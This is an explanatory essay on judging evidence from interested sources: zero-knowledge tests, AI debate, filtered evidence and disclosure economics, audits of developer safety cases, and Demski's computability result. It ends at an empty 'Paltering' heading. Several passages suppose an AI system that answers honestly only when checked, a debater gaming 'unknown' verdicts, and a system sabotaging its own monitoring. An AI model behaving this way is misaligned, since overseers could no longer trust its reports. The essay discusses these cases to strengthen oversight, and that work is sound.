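Quisquater, Guillou and Berson, in *How to Explain Zero-Knowledge Protocols to Your Children*, illustrate a zero-knowledge proof with a cave that forks into two passages. A secret door connects their far ends and opens to magic words. Mick Ali wants to show a television reporter that he knows the words without revealing them. He goes in alone and walks down one passage. The reporter then comes to the fork, tosses a coin and calls out the side on which Mick must emerge. Mick can always obey if he knows the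 words, but otherwise he succeeds only when he happens to have picked the right side. He passes the test 40 times in a row. A bluffer's chance of doing this is 1 in 2^40, or about one in a trillion.

A rival reporter then makes the same film with an actor who doesn't know the words. About half the scenes go wrong, and the reporter cuts them. The two could have avoided the cuts by agreeing on the 40 calls in advance. In court, the experts can't tell the films apart.

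The first reporter knows that the calls were random, but a viewer has to take this on trust. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 50% chance that Mick knows the words and, if he doesn't, a 25% chance that he and the reporter would fake a film. If Mick would certainly make the film when he does know the words, seeing it raises the viewer's probability to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 80%.

A film with 4,000 scenes would leave it at 80%, because agreeing on 4,000 calls is not much harder than agreeing on 40. A viewer who thinks a fake film is as likely as a genuine one learns nothing.

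In *On Deniability in the Common Reference String and Random Oracle Model*, Pass calls a protocol *deniable* if the verifier could have produced a convincing transcript without the prover. This property may appeal to people who want to prove something in private, but it is a drawback when an AI developer needs to convince the public. A reviewer who checks 60 random entries in a model's record may learn a lot. Someone who reads the reviewer's report learns as much only if they trust that the reviewer chose the entries at random, since a dishonest reviewer could have picked 60 that were known to be true. Readers can check a satisfying assignment or a Lean proof for themselves, so they don't have to trust a reviewer.

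One remedy, which *ZKPs* (2020) describes, is for the outsider to repeat the test with questions of their own. This requires the prover's cooperation every time. Publicly chosen random questions can convince everyone at once. For example, the developer could publish the fingerprint of its record on Monday and let Tuesday's national lottery numbers decide which entries to test. This removes the problem if several conditions hold:

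- The prover commits to its record before anyone can know the questions.
- Neither the prover nor the questioner can predict or influence them.
- The prover has to report the result of every test, so it can't try many records and show only the one that passed.
- Outsiders can check the answers themselves or trust whoever does.

Filming the coin in the cave would therefore help only if the coin was fair and the film had no cuts.

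Computers usually choose the verifier's random questions without a lottery. In the *Fiat–Shamir* method, the prover applies a hash function to its own earlier messages and uses the output as the questions. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so the recipient can forward the proof and it will convince the next reader too. But a hash function is not truly random. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) showed that in one widely studied protocol, for any hash function, a prover can construct a computation for which a false claim passes. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025) calls the situations where this works highly contrived, but notes that the result rules out any general proof that the method is secure.

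### Reasons that the honest party cannot convey

Even a prover that wants to persuade everyone may be unable to explain how it knows the answer. Barnes and Christiano hypothesise that there are broadly two ways to know things, reasoning step by step and generalising from data. Debate suits step-by-step reasoning, because the opponent can dispute a step, but is less suited to generalising from data, because an expert's feel for a problem, like that of the physics debaters, may not break down into steps. A comment on the post suggests filling this gap with *imitative generalisation*, which means training a model to write down background knowledge that people could use to make good predictions themselves.

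A judge can sometimes trust an expert's pattern recognition without understanding it. If a physician reads 190 of 200 test scans correctly, that is good evidence that they will read the next one correctly, provided it resembles the others and the physician has no reason to lie. The same test is weaker evidence for an AI system that may be dishonest, because the system could answer truthfully whenever it expected someone to know the answer and lie otherwise. The test is also impossible in subjects where no answers are known.

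Experts learn from examples how much their clues overlap. Ten clues that each double the odds of a conclusion together multiply those odds by 1,024 if the clues are independent, but only by two if they all repeat the same information. A debater could present each clue truthfully and still leave the judge unable to tell how much the clues together should change the odds. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that debate may not work for tasks without clear standards of success, partly because there is no good way to combine correlated evidence.

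An honest debater that can't show the judge the right answer may still be able to show that the judge's own theory doesn't settle the question. A co-author of the safety case by Buhl and colleagues suggested this in an online discussion, using Newtonian physics as an analogy. Suppose AI systems have found a better theory that people can't follow. People still know the range of energies and distances over which they have tested Newton's theory. A debater can argue that the answer depends on applying Newton's theory outside that range, and the judge can check this against the record of past tests. The judge then has grounds to answer "unknown".

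For example, a judge who knows only Newton's theory might have to decide whether a clock on a navigation satellite will stay in step with one on the ground. Newton's theory implies that it will, but the satellite's clock gains about 38 microseconds a day, which would soon make positions wrong by kilometres. A debater who knew this from relativity, but couldn't explain relativity to the judge, could still point out that nobody had compared clocks so precisely at that speed and height. The judge would then have a reason to test a clock before relying on the system.

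A verdict of "unknown" keeps the judge from accepting a false answer, but also from accepting the true one, so the protocol gives up some completeness to keep its soundness. A dishonest debater could also ask for this verdict whenever the truth was inconvenient, much as a debater facing a long argument can claim that it contains a hidden error. To prevent this, the rules could require the debater to name a specific limit that the judge can check, such as the highest speed at which anyone has tested the theory.

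A critic in the same discussion doubted that people could find such limits in philosophy, because they can see that formal theories of rational choice give wrong answers to some questions but can't say exactly where the theories are reliable. The author replied that the limits of an old theory often appear before its replacement does. Astronomers knew by 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, but Einstein explained why only in 1915. Philosophers likewise know of specific games in which older theories of rational choice fail, though they haven't agreed on a better theory. So "unknown" is a reasonable verdict on questions that resemble those games, but the option of giving that verdict offers less protection where nobody has yet noticed a failure.

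The author also conceded that this approach limits what people gain from AI, because the systems would know things that people couldn't use. That may be acceptable for a developer who can wait. The loss would be much more serious if several AI systems were competing and only those acting on the better theory could succeed.

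## What to infer from a source that presents one side

The debater in the satellite example wanted the judge to know the truth but couldn't explain it. Other sources are easy to understand and say nothing false, but leave out whatever would hurt their case. They offer *filtered evidence*, which is true evidence selected because it supports a conclusion. Checking each statement doesn't protect the judge, because every statement is true.

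Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Read the Sequences) describes a *clever arguer* whose job is to sell you a closed box that may contain a diamond. The law forbids him to lie but lets him withhold any fact. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. If there are enough such signs to choose from, and you raise your estimate each time he mentions one, he can make you believe whatever he wants about any box.

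The mistake is to update on the stamp alone. You have also learned that the arguer chose to mention it, so you should ask how likely he was to say this if the box holds a diamond, and how likely if it doesn't. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule becomes

odds after = odds before × Pr(source says this | claim true) / Pr(source says this | claim false).

The Monty Hall problem shows that the same evidence can support different conclusions, depending on the speaker's rule for what to reveal. One of three doors hides $100,000, and a contestant picks door 1. The host then opens door 2 and reveals an empty room. If he always opens an unchosen door that he knows to be empty, door 3 now has a two in three chance of hiding the money. If he always opens door 2 whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely. If he opens a door only when the contestant has picked the right one, the money must be behind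 door 1.

### Three favourable results out of ten

A company claims its product works. Each test of the product has a 0.6 chance of a favourable result if the claim is true and a 0.4 chance if it is false. A listener who initially gives the claim a 50% chance of being true sees three favourable results.

If the company ran only those three tests and would have published them whatever the results, each result multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Together, the three results multiply the odds by 3.375, so the probability that the claim is true rises to 3.375/4.375, or 77%.

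Now suppose the company has ten results and would show three favourable ones whenever it could. The listener learns only that at least three of the ten were favourable. With p as the chance of a favourable result, the probability of this is

1 − [(1 − p)^10 + 10p(1 − p)^9 + 45p²(1 − p)^8],

which is 98.8% if the claim is true and 83.3% if it is false. The probability that the claim is true therefore rises only to 0.988/(0.988 + 0.833), or 54%.

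| How the company came to show three favourable results | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| It ran three tests and reports everything | 77% |
| It ran five and shows three favourable results if it can | 68% |
| It ran ten and shows three favourable results if it can | 54% |
| It ran 20 and shows three favourable results if it can | 50% |
| It ran ten and shows every favourable result it has | 16% |

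In the last row, the other seven results must have been unfavourable, so the same three results are strong evidence against the claim.

Listeners often don't know which row applies to them. Someone who thinks the first and third rows equally likely beforehand should end up at 57%, much closer to 54% than to 77%. A company with ten results nearly always has three favourable ones to show, whereas a company with three results rarely does, so seeing three favourable results is evidence that the company selected them. This calculation is short because the company has few options. When a source can choose from many kinds of statement, the correction can be impossible to compute.

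Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a similar case, in which a buyer has time for only a few of a seller's observations. In one equilibrium of the model, the seller reports the most favourable observations and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. For example, if a seller with ten test scores shows a 9 and two 8s, the buyer concludes that the other seven are 8 or lower.

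### Why silence should give a source away

A listener who knows what the source could have proved can learn something even from its silence. Economists call the argument for this *unravelling*. Suppose a source knows a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. It can prove the number or say nothing, but it can't lie. It wants the listener's estimate to be as high as possible.

1. If every source stays silent, the listener's best estimate is the average, 3. A source with a 4 or a 5 does better by disclosing it.
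2. Silence now means 1, 2 or 3, so the estimate falls to 2. A source with a 3 therefore discloses it.
3. Silence now means 1 or 2, and the estimate falls to 1.5. A source with a 2 discloses it.
4. Only a source with a 1 has no reason to speak, so the listener can read silence as a 1.

Vague statements don't help the source either. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says there are at least six, a buyer should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven".

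Milgrom has a short proof that covers every kind of report. The seller can always disclose everything, so no seller will settle for a report that leaves the buyer's estimate below the truth. The estimates are therefore never too low. But a rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so they can never be too high either. The buyer therefore learns everything relevant to the decision, even though the seller would have liked to hide some of it.

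The argument requires that disclosure costs nothing and that the buyer knows the seller has the information, can verify whatever the seller discloses, and draws the right conclusion from silence. Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", something real buyers can seldom do.

### Where unravelling stops

Grossman's apple example shows what happens when these conditions fail. Suppose every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely and the seller gets a price equal to the buyer's estimate.

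| What the situation is | Sellers who say nothing | Buyer's estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold | Those with an empty box | 0 |
| A label costs as much as ten apples | Those with fewer than about 20 | 10 |
| Half of all sellers don't know the number | Those who don't know, and those who know of fewer than about 41 | 41 |
| The buyer reads nothing into silence | Those with fewer than 50 | 50 |

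**Disclosure is expensive or difficult.** In the second row, a seller with 15 apples could prove it, but would keep only five apples' worth after paying for the label, compared with ten by staying silent. Explaining the evidence can also be the main difficulty. Grossman mentions a doctor who could justify a claim to expertise in ulcers only by giving the patient years of medical training.

**The source may have no evidence.** Ronald Dye analysed this problem in 1985. A seller who has counted only three apples can keep quiet and pass for one who never counted. To find the cut-off, write t for the largest share of a full box that an informed seller will hide. For every uninformed seller, whose box is half full on average, there are t informed sellers who stay silent, with boxes that are t/2 full on average. At the cut-off, silence and disclosure bring the same price, so

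(1/2 + t × t/2) / (1 + t) = t,

which gives t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. The buyer is still right on average but badly overpays for the emptiest boxes. Honest sellers who don't know the number lose money, since their boxes hold 50 apples on average.

**Listeners may be naive.** The buyer in the last row pays for 50 apples, but the boxes hold only about 25 on average.

*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* reviews several other explanations from the literature for why a source might not disclose evidence. A source may avoid collecting evidence so that nobody can ask for it later, or a firm may hold back good news today because disclosing it would make later silence harder to explain. In practice, most restaurants do not post their hygiene grades unless the law makes them, and universities often publicise only the rankings in which they do well.

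If a seller can't prove quality, a promise to pay for failures can sometimes replace proof. In Grossman's second model, a buyer can't inspect how well a car is built but can easily tell when it breaks down. A seller who offers less than a full warranty then gives the buyer reason to suspect poor quality. This works only if the seller can affect breakdowns only through quality, and if the buyer can collect on the warranty.

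### When weak evidence counts against its own side

A weak argument can count against the side that makes it, just as silence does in unravelling. If a prosecutor calls only one witness, whose evidence is circumstantial, a juror may become less convinced of the defendant's guilt, because a prosecutor with better evidence would have used it. Psychologists call this the *weak evidence effect*. In experiments by McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002), people heard two sides of a dispute, and a case that weakly supported one side often made them more confident in the other.

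Several explanations fit this result. People might compare a weak case with a standard they expect any case to meet, without thinking about who chose the evidence. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) tested whether people take into account that the source chose the evidence. If they do, weak evidence should backfire only with people who expect the source to show its best evidence.

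Their test was a game called the Stick Contest. A judge has to decide whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, average more or less than 5 inches. One contestant wants the judge to say "longer" and the other wants "shorter". Both can see all the sticks, and each reveals one. The 723 participants first said which sticks they expected each contestant to show from a sample set. Then they acted as judges, seeing one stick and giving their opinion on a 100-point scale.

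A contestant who argues for "longer" might show a stick of only 6 inches, or the equivalent 4-inch stick for "shorter". Among the 67% of participants who had expected contestants to show their strongest stick first, average support for the contestant's side was then 34.7, well below the neutral 50. Among the other participants it was 50.1, so the weak stick had almost no effect on them.

Assume that every whole number of inches is equally likely for each stick. If a stick picked at random measures 6 inches, the chance that the average exceeds 5 is 54%. If 6 inches is the *longest* of the five, the chance is less than 3%. The first group therefore moved in the right direction, but much less than they should have if they were sure of the contestant's strategy.

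Barnett and colleagues did not assign people to the two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they thought. Their model of a listener who reasons about the source's motives fitted the answers a little better than models without such reasoning, but the advantage was small compared with the uncertainty. The difference between the groups is better evidence of such reasoning. A clever source may anticipate this scepticism and avoid its strongest argument to look neutral.

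### How people handle missing evidence

Other experiments suggest that people often don't think about missing evidence at all. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that many listeners are not sceptical enough about silence unless they get repeated feedback. They used the game with a hidden number from 1 to 5. The sender could report the number truthfully or say nothing, and earned more when the receiver guessed higher. The receiver earned more when the guess was closer to the hidden number. In the working-paper version, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) report results from 324 participants who each played 45 rounds.

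Senders disclosed about 95% of 4s and 5s and over 80% of 3s, but only 44.5% of 2s, although unravelling predicts that they would always disclose a 2. When a sender stayed silent, receivers who got no feedback guessed about 2.2 or 2.3 on average, while the disclosure rates imply that the hidden numbers averaged only about 1.7. A sender with a 2 therefore did better by hiding it.

People who played both roles still guessed too high after silence, even though many of them hid low numbers as senders. Receivers also made similar mistakes when the stakes were ten times higher. When receivers learned the true number after every round, their average guess after silence fell to 1.9, and overestimation had almost disappeared by the last 15 rounds. Telling participants how often senders had disclosed each number had no such effect. Many real decisions are more like the rounds without feedback, since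 people who buy a house or approve a new technology rarely find out soon afterwards what the source withheld.

In this game, receivers had to work out the sender's strategy. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) removed that difficulty by using a computer as the source and explaining its rule to participants. The computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants estimated their average. After seeing one number, they guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every other number on the side they had guessed, adding randomly chosen numbers from the other side if there were fewer than three.

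In one task, participants first saw 150. Those who guessed "above" then saw 110, 130 and 70. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70, and the best estimate of the average was

(150 + 110 + 130 + 70 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 100.

Averaging only the four visible numbers gives 115. The median answer among the 74 people in this condition was 110. A control group of 38 had the same information, except that the computer displayed a 70 for each missing low number and a 130 for each missing high one. Their median answer was 100, so they could do the arithmetic when the missing numbers were filled in.

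Across three versions of the task, Enke classified 60% of participants as either correcting fully for the missing numbers or ignoring them completely. In another version, the computer picked the visible numbers at random, so there was no selection to correct for. Many people still averaged only the numbers they saw, although they knew that the hidden ones would average 100. This suggests that the hidden numbers never came to mind. Consistent with this, an on-screen reminder to consider them cut neglect by about half, and harder arithmetic increased it.

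Feedback did not reduce neglect here, although it had in the disclosure game. One possible reason is that Enke's participants learned only the true average, whereas receivers in the disclosure game learned the number the sender had hidden. Enke's participants also got feedback on only six tasks before the ones that counted.

People make a similar mistake with arguments. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) showed 203 students videos of actors playing lawyers in two civil cases. Some saw only one lawyer and knew they were missing the other. They had to predict how many of 20 jurors who had heard both sides would favour the plaintiff.

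| What the students saw | Average prediction, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Plaintiff's lawyer only | 12.6 |
| Both lawyers | 9.9 |
| Defendant's lawyer only | 7.7 |

Students who saw one side were also more confident. They gave ranges averaging 7.9 votes wide when asked for one they were 90% sure contained the true number, compared with 8.6 for students who saw both sides. A one-sided story is more coherent, and people seem to treat coherence as a sign of accuracy.

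In a later experiment, Brenner and colleagues gave 149 students written arguments for one side of each case. Students who read the plaintiff's side and students who read the defendant's made predictions that differed by an average of 7.1 votes. When students first rated how strong they expected the missing side to be, the gap fell to 2.7 votes. They rated it only slightly weaker than the side they had read, so the main problem was failing to think about the missing side, rather than underestimating it.

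These results may also explain why most people in the Stick Contest were sceptical. Before judging, every participant had to predict which stick a contestant would show. This probably worked much like Enke's reminder, which people don't get when they meet an advocate in ordinary life.

### When the source's motive does not matter

Someone who has learned to distrust filtered evidence can make the opposite mistake and ignore every argument from an interested party. Yudkowsky warns that people can use the objection "that argument was filtered" against any evidence they dislike. In the example with ten results, the three favourable ones still raise the probability from 50% to 54%, so a reader should give them less weight but not ignore them.

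How much to discount an argument also depends on what the listener already knows. Someone who has followed a dispute for years has probably heard the best arguments on both sides, so hearing an opponent repeat one of them gives no new reason to think that better evidence is missing. A newcomer who has heard only one side has much more reason for caution.

Some evidence needs no discount for one-sided selection. A satisfying assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable, whatever the prover's motive. Selection weakens other evidence by making it likely to appear even when the claim is false. But a false claim has no valid proof, however many attempts the prover discards, so the probability of seeing one is zero. The prover's honesty matters only for what the proof does not cover, such as whether the formal statement means what the prover says it does.

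Evidence with a small chance of error falls in between. If a false claim passes a test 5% of the time, a source that secretly repeats the test 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one pass to present. But if the chance of a false pass is one in a trillion, as with the 40 calls in the cave, even a million secret attempts have only about a one in a million chance of producing a pass. A judge who can't find out how many times a source tried can therefore ask for a test so strict that the number of attempts hardly matters.

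### A developer's own safety case

The company that wants to use or sell an AI system usually produces the safety case for it. The company decides which tests to run, sees the results first and chooses which ones to report. Outsiders seldom have enough access to supply what is missing, so competing sources do little to correct the document. Readers should therefore treat it as filtered evidence, even if every sentence in it is true.

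Readers can use the same reasoning to decide which parts to discount. A formal proof that a piece of software cannot send data outside a network holds regardless of what the company left out, provided that the proof covers the software in use. A report of three tests in which the system behaved well is much weaker evidence if the company may have run ten. Weak evidence on an important point may even count against the company. If testing whether the system would sabotage its own monitoring is easy and routine, and the safety case contains only a general argument that sabotage is unlikely, readers should suspect that the company has an unfavourable result or chose not to look.

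Readers can't be sure what a company's silence means, because the company may have an innocent reason for it. Publishing the details of a test for dangerous abilities could help people misuse them, and a small company may never have run the test. These are the first two failures of unravelling, and an independent reviewer can reduce both. A reviewer who keeps details confidential makes disclosure less risky, so the danger of misuse is no longer a good reason for silence. A reviewer with access to internal records can tell whether the company never ran a test or the system failed it. If the reviewer can also require certain tests, the company gains nothing by avoiding them.

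Suppose a reviewer gets the complete list of ten tests, picks three at random and finds that all three had favourable results. The probability of the claim then rises to 77%, as it would if the company had run only three tests and reported them all. The company might have chosen the same three results, but they are much stronger evidence when the reviewer picks them at random. If the reviewer reads all ten results and only three are favourable, the probability falls to 16%. Both calculations depend on a complete list, so the company should register each test before running it.

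Review also helps when readers are naive, because the reviewer's task includes asking what is missing. The experiments suggest that even a simple prompt can help, so a standard form might require the reviewer to name the strongest evidence against the system's safety and the tests omitted from the safety case.

None of this helps if the company selects the review in the same way as the tests. Suppose each reviewer has a 20% chance of mistakenly approving an unsafe system, and the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If the company can consult five of them and publish only a favourable report, the chance that at least one approves an unsafe system is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. The error rate stays at 20% only if someone other than the company chooses the reviewer, or if the company commits to publishing the report before it knows the verdict.

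## Why correcting for selection can be impossible to compute

A source that argues from mathematics has an endless supply of true statements, unlike the company with ten test results, and no listener has worked out how all those statements bear on each other. Abram Demski, who studies how reasoners with limited computing power should treat unproved statements, shows in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* how a hostile source, or *troll*, could exploit this.

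Suppose a listener is undecided about a conjecture A. The troll looks for a theorem B that the listener would think unlikely if A were true, and proves "if A, then B". The proof is valid because B is true whether or not A is. The listener now has to rule out the case where A is true and B is false. That case made up more than half of A's probability, so the odds of A fall by more than half. Demski compares this to hearing about the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that one can cut a ball into a few pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the same size. The paradox follows from the axiom of choice, a standard assumption in mathematics, so hearing about it may make people doubt the axiom.

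Ten such proofs divide the odds of A by more than 1,000. The troll can then do the same to "not A" and raise the odds of A again, without ever saying anything false. Demski proves that the troll can always find another suitable B if a computer could calculate the listener's probabilities and the listener gives no theorem a probability of zero.

A listener could try to correct for selection by asking why the source chose to show these proofs and not others. Someone suggested this to Demski, who had not yet found a good way to model it. A listener who expected the troll to present evidence against A would have little reason to lower A's probability when that evidence arrived. But to predict what the source will present, the listener needs beliefs about how it chooses what to say, and Demski later argued that this creates another problem.

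### Four conditions that cannot all hold

In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), Demski considers a listener who hears a series of remarks and updates on each by Bayes' rule. The listener cannot meet all of these conditions at once:

- The listener has a *rich hypothesis space*. For any set of statements that a program could list one by one, even an endless set, the listener gives some probability to the speaker listing it.
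- The listener believes that the speaker is *honest*. The speaker may leave things out, but the listener is certain of anything it claims. In symbols, Pr(X | speaker claims X at time t) = 1.
- The listener has *minimally consistent* beliefs, so the probabilities of a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1.
- The listener has *computable* beliefs, so a program could calculate each probability as accurately as anyone likes in a finite time.

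The consistency condition is much weaker than ordinary probability theory, which requires that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of how demanding this is. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation. It is unsurprising that such beliefs are impossible to compute, but Demski's listener only has to avoid blatant contradictions.

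### The proof

A speaker could go through all possible strings of symbols in order, checking whether each is a valid proof from the standard axioms of arithmetic. If it is, the speaker states the theorem it proves. If not, the speaker says "1 = 1". The speaker will eventually state every theorem of arithmetic.

Let H be the hypothesis that the speaker works this way. A rich hypothesis space gives H some prior probability, say one in a million. H predicts every remark correctly, while the other hypotheses keep predicting some incorrectly. If each remark halves the other hypotheses' combined weight, H will have a probability of about 68% after 21 remarks.

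For any theorem T, even one that the speaker won't reach for a billion years, H implies that the speaker will claim T at some particular time. The listener must therefore think this claim at least 68% likely. Since the listener is certain of anything the speaker claims, the listener must also think T at least 68% likely. By minimal consistency, "not T" is then at most 32% likely.

A method for calculating the listener's probability for a statement to within ten percentage points could also be used to sort statements. Those with a result above 50% would be labeled "theorem", and the rest "refutable". The labels would be correct for every theorem and every statement whose negation is a theorem, but statements that arithmetic can neither prove nor refute could get either label.

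No program can do this. If one could, someone could write a program D that runs it on the statement "D prints 1", then prints 0 if the answer is "theorem" and 1 if the answer is "refutable". D always finishes, so its output can be proved in arithmetic by going through its steps. If D prints 1, the statement is therefore a theorem, but the sorting program answered "refutable". If D prints 0, the statement is refutable, but the sorting program answered "theorem". The sorting program is wrong in both cases, so the listener's beliefs cannot be computable.

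Demski labels the result "Theorem(/Conjecture)" and only sketches the proof informally. The main steps are short and look sound, but a full proof would have to specify the language of the listener's beliefs and exactly what counts as a hypothesis about the speaker.

Correcting for selection can be impossible to compute even when the speaker is much simpler than the listener. Here, the listener can predict the next remark by checking one string of symbols, but has difficulty working out what the whole pattern of remarks implies about a statement the speaker hasn't made yet.

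### What the listener could give up

Trusting the speaker a little less does not solve the problem. If the listener gives each claim only a 90% chance of being true, T still has a probability of at least 0.68 × 0.9, or about 61%. As more remarks confirm H, H's probability approaches 100%, so the argument works for any fixed level of trust above 50%. The listener could avoid this result only by giving some of the speaker's claims at most a 50% chance of being true, even though the speaker has never said anything false.

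Giving up minimal consistency would be worse. A listener who gives both T and "not T" a 90% chance should be willing to pay 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if T is true, and 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if T is false. The two tickets cost $1.80 and only one of them pays out, so the listener loses 80 cents whether or not T is true.

Without computability, the theory describes an ideal reasoner that no person or machine could imitate. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that if every truth of arithmetic must have probability 1, no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities. The most natural weaker requirement, based on what one can prove, allows definable probabilities but not computable ones.

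Updating can also make computable beliefs uncomputable. In *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) constructed two quantities for which a program can calculate the joint probabilities, but no program can calculate the probabilities of one given the other. Adding suitable random noise to the measurements removes this problem. Noise would not help Demski's listener, who updates on a finite number of plain remarks and can already do so by simple division.

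**A narrower set of hypotheses.** The listener could instead rule out speakers like the one in the proof. Sam Eisenstat found a way to do this that also defeats trolls, which Demski describes in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018). The listener starts with a fixed probability μ(S) of drawing each sentence S, and imagines that nature draws true sentences one at a time. Nature discards any draw that contradicts earlier ones by simple rules for "and", "or" and "not". Until the remarks settle S, it could always be the next draw, and so could its negation. The probability of S therefore stays between

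μ(S) and 1 − μ(not S),

in whatever order a troll presents its proofs. A program can calculate these probabilities, and they settle down in the long run.

For most sentences, however, this protection is very weak. The values of μ add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a value of 1% or more, and a troll can still push nearly all the others very close to 0 or 1. The listener also learns nothing about how the speaker chooses its remarks. A comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* compares the listener to someone who sees a source reveal one blue block after another from a pile thought to contain many red ones, but never comes to expect that the next block will be blue. Eisenstat's method therefore limits the damage from selected evidence without correcting for the selection. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* reports a search for a richer version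 based on programs that print whole lists of sentences, but the four conditions limit what any such attempt can achieve.

A strict Bayesian starts with one set of probabilities and changes them only in response to new evidence. *Logical induction*, the method of Garrabrant and colleagues, also lets them change as the reasoner thinks. It treats each sentence as a share that will be worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the sentence's probability. Simple programs trade these shares. If the shares for X and "not X" each cost 30 cents, a trader can buy both for 60 cents and be guaranteed $1, without interpreting X. The reasoner must set its prices so that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

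Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can do this. It learns many patterns before it can prove the individual cases. For example, if it can find no pattern in the distant digits of π, it eventually gives each digit about a 10% chance of being a 7. It can also give a high probability to a speaker listing every theorem and a low probability to a particular theorem, because it has not yet connected the two. It escapes Demski's argument because its probabilities are guaranteed to be fully consistent only in the limit of infinite time.

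The disadvantage of logical induction is that the program's beliefs may take a very long time to become accurate, and there is no general way to calculate how long. Garrabrant and colleagues describe its running time as "abysmal" and do not intend the program for practical use. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

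### Whether the result is about filtering

A reader of Demski's post asked why the listener could not be mistaken about what the theorems are and give the speaker only a 1% chance of ever claiming T. Demski replied that Bayesian belief does not allow this. People can accept a set of axioms without noticing one of their consequences, but a Bayesian who gives H a 68% chance must immediately give at least a 68% chance to everything H implies.

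The reader then objected, largely correctly, that the problem comes from expecting the listener to know now everything that a program will ever print, and has little to do with honesty or filtered evidence. The speaker in the proof eventually states every theorem, so it isn't hiding any. If the listener needed a computable probability that the speaker will ever claim T, the contradiction would follow even if the speaker were a habitual liar.

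Honesty does matter in Demski's version, though. The listener needs probabilities only for claims at particular times, and can calculate what H predicts for any given time by running the speaker's program up to that time. But if the listener trusts the speaker, the probability of T has to reflect all these predictions at once, however far in the future they are. Demski pointed out that each condition is compatible with the listener's hypotheses including a perfect model of the speaker. Another reader similarly argued that the conflict comes from combining the beliefs, not from any one of them.

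Demski conceded that the post mainly challenged orthodox Bayesians. The idea came from thinking about filtered evidence, and Demski maintained that it does pose a problem for the Bayesian treatment. But Demski thought its main value for researchers was as a negative result about giving Eisenstat's method a richer way to learn. It does not affect simple cases such as the company's ten test results.

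### Two camps of news sources

RationalDino thought that Demski's result lacked a practical example and offered one in *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* (2023). Suppose news sources belong to two camps. Each camp contains some reliable sources, which report selected parts of the same reality, but readers don't know which sources are reliable or how many there are. Anyone persuaded by one camp will believe most of its sources and distrust most of the other's. Readers' opinions about events therefore both depend on and affect which sources they trust.

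Such beliefs form a *Bayesian network*, a set of uncertain statements with links showing which depend directly on which. *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* (2013) cites proofs that updating a network exactly is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, and that even rough approximations can be. RationalDino concludes that readers cannot feasibly work out which report should make them switch from one camp's view to the other's. This impossibility is weaker than Demski's because a program could do the calculation, but as far as anyone knows, the time it needs can become impractically long as the network grows.

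These proofs leave a gap in the argument, because they show only that some networks are hard, and this one may not be. Suppose the only unknown is which camp is right, and each report is 1.5 times as likely if the source's own camp is right. Ten independent reports from each camp leave the odds even. Four more from one camp raise the odds that it is right to 1.5⁴, or about five to one. That is a large change, but calculating it takes only a few multiplications. The network would be hard only if the reports and the sources' reliability depended on each other in much more complicated ways, which is possible but needs a proof.

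One reader objected that the claim would not be interesting if it were true only because updating is hard in general. RationalDino replied that good approximations are feasible when every belief in the network has a probability well away from 0 and 1, and that the difficulty comes from two belief systems that exclude each other. But real news sources are rarely always right or always wrong, so this reply may count against the example. Another reader asked for a mathematical definition of the network and a proof, which the post does not contain.

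Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2018) prove that a related problem is hard in *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard*. They consider fully rational people who each have some private evidence about a question. These people repeatedly tell their neighbours in a network which answer they think most likely, and update on what their neighbours tell them. To interpret an announcement, a person has to work out what the neighbour may have heard from others, who were doing the same. Deciding what to announce is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, and so is telling whether a person should be almost certain of one answer or almost certain of another. This is true even though nobody in the model lies or takes sides.

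News readers can often look at the evidence itself, unlike the people in Hązła and colleagues' model, who have only each other's opinions. Readers of RationalDino's post suggested comparing a report about a new law with its text, a report about a trial with the court's ruling, and a science story with the original paper.

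## How true statements lead to false conclusions

A reader can confirm every statement in a news report against its source and still draw a false conclusion. An argument needs true claims and a link from those claims to the conclusion, but someone who checks it one statement at a time examines only the claims. If the speaker leaves the link unstated, the listener has to infer it and can get it wrong even though every sentence in the argument is true.

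### Paltering

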